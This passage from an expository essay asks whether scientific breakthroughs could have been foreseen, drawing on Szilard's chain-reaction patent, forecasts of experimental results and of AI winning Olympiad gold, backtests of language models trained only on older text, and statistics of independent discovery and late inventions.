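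Szilard told this story, which makes him sound prescient, decades later, when he knew which parts of the idea had worked. A patent application he filed in 1934 is a better record of what he thought at the time. He kept it secret by assigning it to the British Admiralty, because he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and understood what a chain reaction could mean. The patent contains the central idea of a chain reaction carried by particles like neutrons, but much of the rest is wrong. Its main example alternates carbon with beryllium and depends on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. A simpler version, in which beryllium turns one neutron into two, would have used up energy instead of releasing it. A passage that Szilard later deleted came closer. It described chains of ordinary neutrons and mentioned uranium and thorium as examples of unstable elements,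 but he had no evidence that either would release extra neutrons.

A physicist who read the patent in 1934 could reasonably have given it a low probability. Szilard was unusually well prepared in early 1939, when he heard that German chemists had split uranium. The physicist Edward Teller remembered that Szilard came to Washington and "told me what now is obvious", that if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, the number of neutrons could double at every step and pass a million after twenty. Teller added that nobody knew yet whether uranium released any extra neutrons. The conclusion he called obvious depended on that condition, which Fermi, an excellent physicist, gave a 10 percent probability.

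Famous blunders like Rutherford's are also a selected sample. Suppose scientists hear of 100 bold ideas, give each a 5 percent chance, and five of them work. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.0475. A collector of foolish quotations will still find five embarrassing dismissals, and has no reason to print the 95 that were right. Collections of visionary quotations have the opposite bias, because they leave out the patents for devices that never worked. Measuring how well people foresee discoveries requires forecasts collected before anyone knew which would turn out to be interesting.

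### Forecasts of research results

Social scientists have collected forecasts of experimental results. In a 2018 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average prediction was quite accurate, and closer to the results than 96 percent of the individual predictions. More senior and more cited academics did no better than the rest.

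DellaVigna then helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned studies and anyone can predict the results. It lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

The average forecast was "quite predictive" of the effect researchers later measured, so a feeling of having expected a finding sometimes reflects real knowledge rather than hindsight bias. But forecasters also overestimated how well treatments would work. Shrinking the forecasts can correct for this. For example, if people predict effects of 6 points on average and the true average is 4, multiplying each new forecast by two thirds will usually improve it.

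Among individual forecasters, academics were somewhat more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's own field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. So a critic's confidence and expertise in the field are not good evidence that the critic would have predicted the result.

An accurate average forecast does not show that everyone knew the result. If 100 people's forecasts are each off by about 10 points and their errors are unrelated, the average will be off by about 1 point, although hardly any of them came that close. In practice, people's errors are partly related, so averaging helps less, but a group's average can still be right about a result that most of its members would have got wrong.

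This record probably makes breakthroughs look more predictable than they are because, as in the experiments on research results, someone else had already thought of the question.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts of technological milestones are rarer. In one well-documented series, forecasters predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which top high school students from around the world try to solve six very hard problems.

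In November 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano looked for something about AI that they disagreed on and could check. In a post from February 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8 percent, and recorded Yudkowsky's as above 16 percent. Christiano later treated it as 16 percent flat. Users of the betting site Manifold, which pays out in play money, opened a market on the question. The same year, 169 experts and superforecasters answered a similar question in a tournament on threats to humanity. Its results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

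In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced systems that had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. The last column of the table gives the surprise in bits, as in the earlier calculation about research findings.

| Forecaster, 2022 | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
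| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| Manifold, after one user bet the price down from 58% | 40% | 0.36 | 1.3 bits |

Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if the AI won, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 percent was twice his own 8 percent. If the AI failed, Christiano would earn only an eighth of a bit, because the chances they had given to failure, 92 and 84 percent, were close. Neither man had called a win likely, and a reader of their forecasts in 2022 would have had no reason to think it was.

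Some of the forecasts were low because the forecasters lacked relevant knowledge. Christiano described his forecast as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought that most people working on deep learning would give a forecast above 16 percent. Another, who had been on the jury of a similar competition, argued that Christiano was treating a gold medal as almost as hard as solving the hardest problem, although in a lucky year a machine could win gold with routine geometry and algebra.

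The jury member was right about that. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and none did. Under his rules the hardest problem was usually the sixth, which both systems missed in 2025. The Google system that solved four problems in 2024 did solve the sixth. But the rules used the third problem instead when the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, as in 2024, and the system missed the third. Christiano's two forecasts, made on the same day about nearly the same ability, score 0.85 and 0.0016.

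Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was weak evidence of progress. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had solved. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold or won it easily. The result therefore depended partly on which problems the jury picked, which nobody making a forecast in 2022 could have known.

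Expectations about the medal also changed quickly. A Google system had come close in 2024, and when OpenAI announced its result, the Manifold price jumped to 93 percent. It may be true that people saw the medal coming in 2024 or 2025 even if nobody did in 2022, so the reference date matters as much here as it does in patent law.

The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on other tests. On three sets of exam-like questions, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores that AI reached, and superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent. But forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50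 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". These rules do well in most years but fail when a breakthrough arrives.

This method is harder to apply to the mathematical results of 2026. The Olympiad takes place every July and has a published threshold for gold, so anyone could write the question years ahead. But a proof of a particular conjecture, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, has no scheduled date, and a forecast that AI will solve "some famous problem" depends on what counts as famous.

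### Asking a model that has never heard the answer

Nobody can recruit experts who have never heard of a famous discovery, but a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what words come next, might be a partial substitute. A model trained only on texts written before the discovery has no information that it happened. Researchers call a test of a forecasting method on past events a backtest.

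Several groups have built models of this kind, including Talkie, which was trained only on texts written before 1931. Its makers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, was highest for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off, according to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. This shows that the model had no knowledge of the future, but the test measures how unfamiliar an event is, which is not necessarily how hard it was to foresee. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test, in which a model trained on texts up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity by itself. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* treats it as an open question whether such models can anticipate later discoveries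 at all.

A failure would be hard to interpret. Talkie is small by present standards, and if it cannot do the physics of 1930, its failure is not evidence of what the physicists of 1930 could have done next. It was also trained only on what people wrote down and others later digitized. A success would be stronger evidence, provided that no later knowledge had leaked in.

Keeping later information out of a model's training data is difficult because old texts come in modern editions with added notes, and archives contain wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913 and tested with questions about 2,344 historical events. If the model can answer questions about events after 1913, later text has leaked into its training data. A model that could not recall any events would also appear free of leaks, so the researchers first had to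 check that it could recall events from before the cutoff. Even a correct answer about an early event might come from a modern account of it.

*SciTBERT* (2026) takes more precautions. It trains a separate model from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2025, using scientific papers, patents and web text. It also rebuilds each model's vocabulary of word fragments, since a list compiled in 2025 would contain pieces of words that nobody used in 2013.

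Most backtests instead use an ordinary modern model and tell it to disregard later knowledge. One prompt, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model to ignore things from after a given year, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now". Judges give juries a similar warning, which seems to be about as ineffective. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that such instructions fail because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. The paper's method splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one, and allows only those that people could have known at the time. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model no credit for an answer if its reasoning uses any later information. The method assumes that models can stop using later facts without forgetting them, which most of Fischhoff's participants failed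 to do.

Leakage can be measured much like hindsight bias. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions settled before the end of its training data with its errors on questions settled afterward. Suppose its average Brier score is 0.12 on the earlier questions and 0.20 on the later ones. Part of the gap is leakage, but part may come from the model knowing more about the world close to its cutoff. The researchers estimate what the earlier score would have been without leaked answers, and attribute only the difference from the actual score to leakage. If the estimate were 0.18, leakage would have improved the model's backtest score by 0.06.

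Even a model with no later knowledge can get hints from the people who test it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that researchers often write the questions from later news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. The model's search tools can also reveal later events. A search restricted to dates before the pandemic still put the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top, because the ranking reflected what became important later. The problem is worst in tests of whether a model could have predicted a discovery. Asking a model with 1933 knowledge whether an element might release two neutrons for each one it absorbs gives away Szilard's idea, just as Mandel's one-page summary of the prior art gave away which earlier products mattered.

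Researchers can avoid leaks by asking current models about discoveries that came after their training ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) takes this approach and finds that skill at scientific reasoning does not guarantee skill at prediction. The paper's automatic auditor checks whether an answer names anything that appeared only after the cutoff, and passes any answer that contains no names. An answer would therefore pass if the model had learned the result but described it in general terms.

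*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research papers from before and after their training cutoffs and found that they did worse on the newer ones. It concluded that much apparent skill at discovery comes from having seen the answer, and that current models could not lead frontier research on their own. The comparison is useful, though it drew on only 30 papers. The conclusion was too broad for mathematics, since a month later an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, whose proof could not have been in its training data.

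### Low forecasts and missing ones

A low forecast shows that a breakthrough looked unlikely to the forecaster, but this doesn't mean the step was hard. The forecaster may know little about the field or expect that nobody will try. Obviousness concerns what competent people would probably find if they looked, whereas someone making a forecast for 2025 also has to guess how many of them will be looking and with how much money.

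Forecasts can also change what happens. Rutherford's dismissal set Szilard thinking about neutrons, but other physicists' doubts held his work back. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements, including uranium, and thought £2,000 would pay for it. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but could not. If a pessimistic forecast keeps an experiment from being funded, the forecast is more likely to come true, at least for a while.

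Most breakthroughs have no earlier forecasts to score. People forecast the answers to questions that someone has already thought to ask, such as whether a machine will win a medal or a treatment will raise test scores. Nobody in 1850 wrote down the odds that natural selection would explain the origin of species, because the few people who could have posed the question already had the answer.

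## Independent discoveries and inventions that came late

Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection by 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus's essay on population, but he had not published it by 1858. That year Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in Southeast Asia who had also read Malthus, sent him the same theory. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, argues that if both men had died young, someone else would have discovered natural selection.

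Wallace was competent and discovered natural selection without having been told about it, so his letter to Darwin is good evidence that the idea was within reach. But Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, and forty years passed before Darwin saw what it meant for species. That delay suggests the idea was not easy to find, even though two people found it independently.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

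In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They took the cases from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, but that nobody can know it in advance.

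Kelly quotes one of their examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The question is persuasive partly because it leaves out nearly everything that turned out not to matter, as Mandel's one-page summaries of the prior art do.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 with the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work. On this view, discoveries with only one finder are the ones that need explaining, and the usual explanation is that the others heard the news and stopped. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes such cases as forestalled multiples. Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who recalled dropping a set of questions after noticing that several other authors had begun to work along the same lines.

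Merton's hypothesis is hard to test, because when only one person made a discovery, a believer can claim that others would have made it too if they hadn't heard about it first. Merton was more careful in a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention. He added that historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

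The telephone is the most famous case. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on February 14, 1876. According to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), Bell arrived a few hours before Gray, but Kelly writes that Gray arrived three hours before Bell. The two sides accused each other of espionage and fraud, and the legal dispute ended in Bell's favor in 1879. Copying is easier to suspect when filings are only hours apart, so the closest dates are not necessarily the best evidence of independence.

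The Bernoulli numbers are a less famous but more convincing case. They are a sequence of fractions that appear in the formulas for adding up powers, such as 1³ + 2³ + 3³ and so on. Takakazu Seki's account of them came out in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* reports that historians who examined possible contacts between the two countries judged the discoveries independent. The match is very specific, so a shared general trend in mathematics does not easily explain it. Anyone who looks for a general formula for these sums will encounter the same fractions.

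### Whether the discoveries were the same

Discoveries that a list counts as one often differ. Kelly notes that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, who both predicted Neptune's position in 1846, had calculated different orbits that happened to coincide that year. During the Second World War, six isolated teams found the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Their versions made different assumptions, and only two teams built the formula into their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory.

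Kelly answers that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its particular form is not, so the electric light was bound to come, but not as a coil of tungsten in an oval bulb. But almost anything counts as a multiple if it is described generally enough. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, but far fewer people had made a bulb that would burn for hundreds of hours and that households could afford. Whoever chooses the description already knows which features turned out to matter, so hindsight can influence the count.

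Automated methods also have trouble identifying independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a program that used citation patterns to pick out 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers checked 80 of the most cited. Sixty-four qualified, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, leaving 34 that were independent. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) compares such pairs, "twin papers" from the same year, to check whether measures of scientific influence are valid.

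Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched about 40 million articles for papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery. One of their examples, which pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, is also a poor example of independence, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data.

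### How many multiples chance would produce

Suppose 100 researchers each have a 1 percent chance of making a certain discovery, and none of them hears about the others' work. On average one will succeed, but the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. When many people each have a small chance, the number of finders approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k finders is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, where m is the average number. With an average of 1, the chance of exactly one finder is also about 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent.

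The table applies this to 1,000 possible discoveries and sets the result beside Merton's list of 264 multiples.

| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Cannot appear |
| One | 368 | Not included |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that a distribution of this kind could account for nearly all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. His summary in *Abstracts 1-199* concludes that luck plays a large part and that progress is largely indeterminate, because more than a third of possible discoveries find no discoverer. Kelly uses the same curve to argue that inventors are interchangeable and inventions inevitable, but it supports only the first claim. If the average is one discoverer per possible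 discovery, chance largely determines both who makes a discovery and whether anyone does.

The 37 percent in the top row of the table comes entirely from the model, because nobody can list the discoveries that nobody made. Simonton later ran six computer simulations with different assumptions, for instance that researchers hear about one another's successes and failures. They produced the same pattern of discoveries made two, three or four times, but gave different figures for how many discoveries everyone missed.

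The model also fits the bottom row poorly, since it predicts about one multiple with six or more finders and Merton's list has eleven. Li and colleagues found a similar excess of large multiples in four sets of data, including Merton's and Simonton's, and reject the Poisson model because of it. The most likely reason for the excess is that the average number of finders varies between discoveries. If the average is 3, nobody makes the discovery 5 percent of the time, and two or more people make it 80 percent of the time. If the average is 0.5, nobody makes it 61 percent of the time, and two or more people make it 9 percent of the time. A list that mixes the two kinds will have more large multiples than a model with a single average predicts.

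### How common multiples are

Lists of famous cases show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that started from a whole population of papers, projects or patents.

| What researchers counted | Share with a near-simultaneous rival |
|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
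| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patents, decisions from 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

The first figure is an estimate. In the survey, 1.2 percent of scientists said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, and Clancy doubles this because the average project is about half finished. The third figure is too high because it includes authors who used a new term in two papers of their own. The protein figure is the most reliable because nearly all structural biologists deposit their results in a shared database before publication.

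The 0.02 percent patent figure is 1,329 official disputes over who invented something first, divided by about 6.3 million patents. Kelly cites research finding that in 45 percent of the disputes studied, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other. This doesn't show that simultaneous invention is routine, because a dispute arises only when two inventors are close together in time. Many rivals give up without a dispute, so the 0.02 percent figure may be much too low.

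Clancy uses the rates to estimate what would have happened without the discoverer. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2.5 percent a year, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is 12 percent. The higher rate may be more realistic for important ideas. Protein structures found by more than one team drew 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Famous breakthroughs may therefore have had many potential discoverers, even if most papers have none. Clancy makes an exception for ideas whose importance nobody could see beforehand, because few people would have been looking for them.

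Wars provide a rough test of Merton's forestalled multiples, because they keep scientists on one side from hearing about discoveries on the other. After the First World War began, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the subjects that scientists on the two sides wrote about became less similar. The Cold War also divided mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on such problems. If discoveries simply came when the time was right, the separated groups' work should have stayed more similar. The evidence is indirect, because the First World War study compared the titles of papers, not the discoveries in them.

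### Inventions that came late

An invention can appear long after its parts because a material or technique was still missing, because nobody wanted the product, because few people were trying, or because the step was hard to think of. Only the last reason makes the invention less obvious.

The search for longitude shows how a missing technique can delay a solution. Sailors and governments badly wanted a way to find a ship's east–west position, and the Moon's movements offered one, but nobody could predict them accurately enough. Merton used the case to show how practical needs direct scientists' attention. Demand alone was not enough, because both the Earth and the Sun pull on the Moon, and predicting its path required Newton's theory of gravity, better measurements and better mathematics. By 1740 mathematicians could write the problem as four differential equations, according to Physics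 Today's *The 18th century battle over lunar motion*. In 1747 Alexis Clairaut and Jean d'Alembert sent their work on the problem to the French Academy on the same day, as William Whewell records in a nineteenth-century history of science. When two people make the same advance at the same time after a long delay, it is usually because something they both needed had just become available.

The bicycle's late arrival is harder to explain. In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais demonstrated a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider steered with a bar and pushed along with his feet. Mechanics in Paris began selling versions with pedals on the front wheel in the 1860s, and the modern layout, with a chain to the back wheel, became popular after John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885.

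Missing techniques explain much of the delay between Drais's machine and the comfortable bicycle, which needs light wheels, good bearings and a precise chain. Manufacturers improved all of these greatly during the nineteenth century. But missing techniques do not explain why nobody introduced Drais's machine earlier, since a skilled cartwright could probably have built one centuries before. Demand may have been low, because roads were bad and people who could afford such a machine could usually afford a horse. The historian Hans-Erhard Lessing has connected the invention with the failed harvests of 1816, which made horses expensive to feed. But Drais had built a four-wheeled carriage driven by its passengers a few years earlier, so he already wanted to replace the horse before the harvests failed. The idea may also have been hard to think of, because a machine that falls over when it stands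 still does not look like a promising vehicle. No record shows how many people had tried and given up, so we cannot tell whether the delay came from this difficulty or from a lack of interest.

Inventors patented a wheeled trunk in 1887 and a wheeled suitcase in 1945, decades before Bernard Sadow received the 1972 patent for the first successful wheeled suitcase. People often cite the wheeled suitcase as an obvious idea that everybody missed, because Sadow's patent came three years after the first Moon landing. But the market for it developed late, since travelers had porters and many walked only short distances with their bags until air travel became common and airports grew. Even then, department stores turned Sadow down before Macy's agreed to sell the suitcase. The delay is therefore almost no evidence of how hard the idea was to think of.

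### Old problems with short solutions

Some of these explanations don't apply to mathematics. A proof doesn't need a factory or customers, and the date of a conjecture shows when people could have started working on it. *Open Problems That Might Be Easy*, an essay by two computer scientists, collects old problems that turned out to have short solutions.

Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parker refuted this with one line:

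27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check by hand that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, but there are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144. A person who tested one set every ten seconds, day and night, would need nearly six years. Lander and Parkin had a computer. The solution came late because earlier mathematicians lacked that tool, and its shortness makes it easy to check but doesn't mean it was easy to find.

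David Barrington's theorem of the 1980s required an insight. Computer scientists wanted to know what a program can compute if it reads a string of yes-or-no answers and can remember only which of five states it is in. Specialists suspected that such a program would have to be enormously long even to count votes. Barrington's solution is easiest to see with five cups in a row.

- Procedure P rearranges the cups in a certain way if statement A is true, and leaves them alone if A is false. Procedure Q does the same for statement B, with a different rearrangement.
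- Run P, then Q, then P backwards, then Q backwards.
- If A is false, P does nothing in either direction, and Q undoes itself. If B is false, P undoes itself. In both cases the cups end where they began.
- If both are true, the cups end in a new order, provided that the two rearrangements give different results depending on which comes first.

The position of the cups therefore shows whether A and B are both true, and the program never has to store either value. Repeating the trick handles much longer formulas, including vote counting. The essay compares the theorem to a chess problem that is simple once solved but was not easy to see in advance. Like Ray Fulkerson, the specialists had expected the wrong answer.

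The best test case is Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy had posed in 1992. The conjecture concerns rules that turn a set of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A rule's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that could each reverse the output if changed alone. The conjecture states that a rule with low sensitivity is also simple by the other standard measures.

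In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial had reduced it to a question about cubes. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and each corner has n neighbors. Choose more than half of the corners. Must some chosen corner have many chosen neighbors? Huang proved that at least one has √n or more. Other mathematicians soon simplified the proof to roughly this:

1. Mark every edge +1 or −1 so that each square face has an odd number of minus signs. This is possible in any dimension: copy the marks of the smaller cube onto one half, reverse them on the other half, and mark the edges between the halves +1.
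2. Put the marks into a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each corner. Multiply the matrix by itself. The two routes between opposite corners of a square cancel, because their signs differ, and only the n routes from each corner to a neighbor and back remain. The result is n times the identity matrix.
3. The matrix can therefore only stretch its special directions, the eigenvectors, by √n or −√n. Its diagonal adds up to zero, so exactly half of the 2ⁿ dimensions belong to √n.
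4. Assignments of numbers that are zero outside the chosen corners fill more than half of the dimensions. Two spaces that together have more than 2ⁿ dimensions must overlap, so some nonzero assignment of this kind is also stretched by √n.
5. Look at the corner with the largest number, ignoring signs. The numbers on its neighbors, with their marks, must add up to √n times that number. None of them is larger, so at least √n of the neighbors are nonzero, and those are all chosen corners.

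Everything here except the signs is standard material in a university linear algebra course, and mathematicians had known it for more than a century. The problem was also well known in its field, and Huang had been returning to it since 2012, so neither a missing technique nor a lack of interest explains the 27-year delay. The remaining explanation is that nobody had thought of changing the signs for this purpose, although Gotsman and Linial's reduction had been available the whole time. The argument fails without the signs, because with plain 1s in their place the routes in step 2 add up instead of canceling.

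However, such cases are a selected sample, like famous failed forecasts, so the essay's examples do not show how often an old problem has a short solution.

### What the timing of a discovery can show

Some discoveries come late and are still made independently by more than one group. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, amplifies microwaves by making excited molecules release their energy together. Albert Einstein described the underlying effect in 1917, but Charles Townes and his colleagues in New York did not build the first maser until 1954. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, uses it as an example of how decades can pass between a technology becoming possible and its appearance. Yet Nikolay Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov in Moscow were developing the same idea at about the same time as Townes, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1964. Radar work during the Second World War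 had given physicists new microwave equipment and the skill to use it. The delay was 37 years if counted from 1917, but only nine if counted from the end of the war.

Even when the starting date is clear, the number of finders depends on how many people were looking and how likely each was to succeed. If 1,000 specialists each have a 0.2 percent chance, the average number of finders is 2. At least one person will then make the discovery 86 percent of the time, and two or more will make it 59 percent of the time. The discovery is obvious for the field as a whole, which was likely to find it, although on average 998 of the specialists would have missed it. Patent law judges obviousness by a single person of ordinary skill, and for that person the discovery was not obvious. Merton made a similar point about genius, describing a great scientist as the equivalent of a large number of less talented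 ones.

As with the cycle double cover conjecture, the amount of work people did matters, not the number of years that passed. If people put 150 person-years of serious work into a problem before anyone solved it (five people working for 30 years, for example), and each person-year had the same independent chance of success, that chance was probably below 2 percent. At 2 percent, so long a run of failures would happen only about one time in twenty. People may have done almost no serious work on the wheeled suitcase, in which case the calculation puts no upper limit on the chance.

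Neither independent discoveries nor inventions that came late directly show whether a breakthrough was foreseeable. Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection, but neither could have predicted that the other would.
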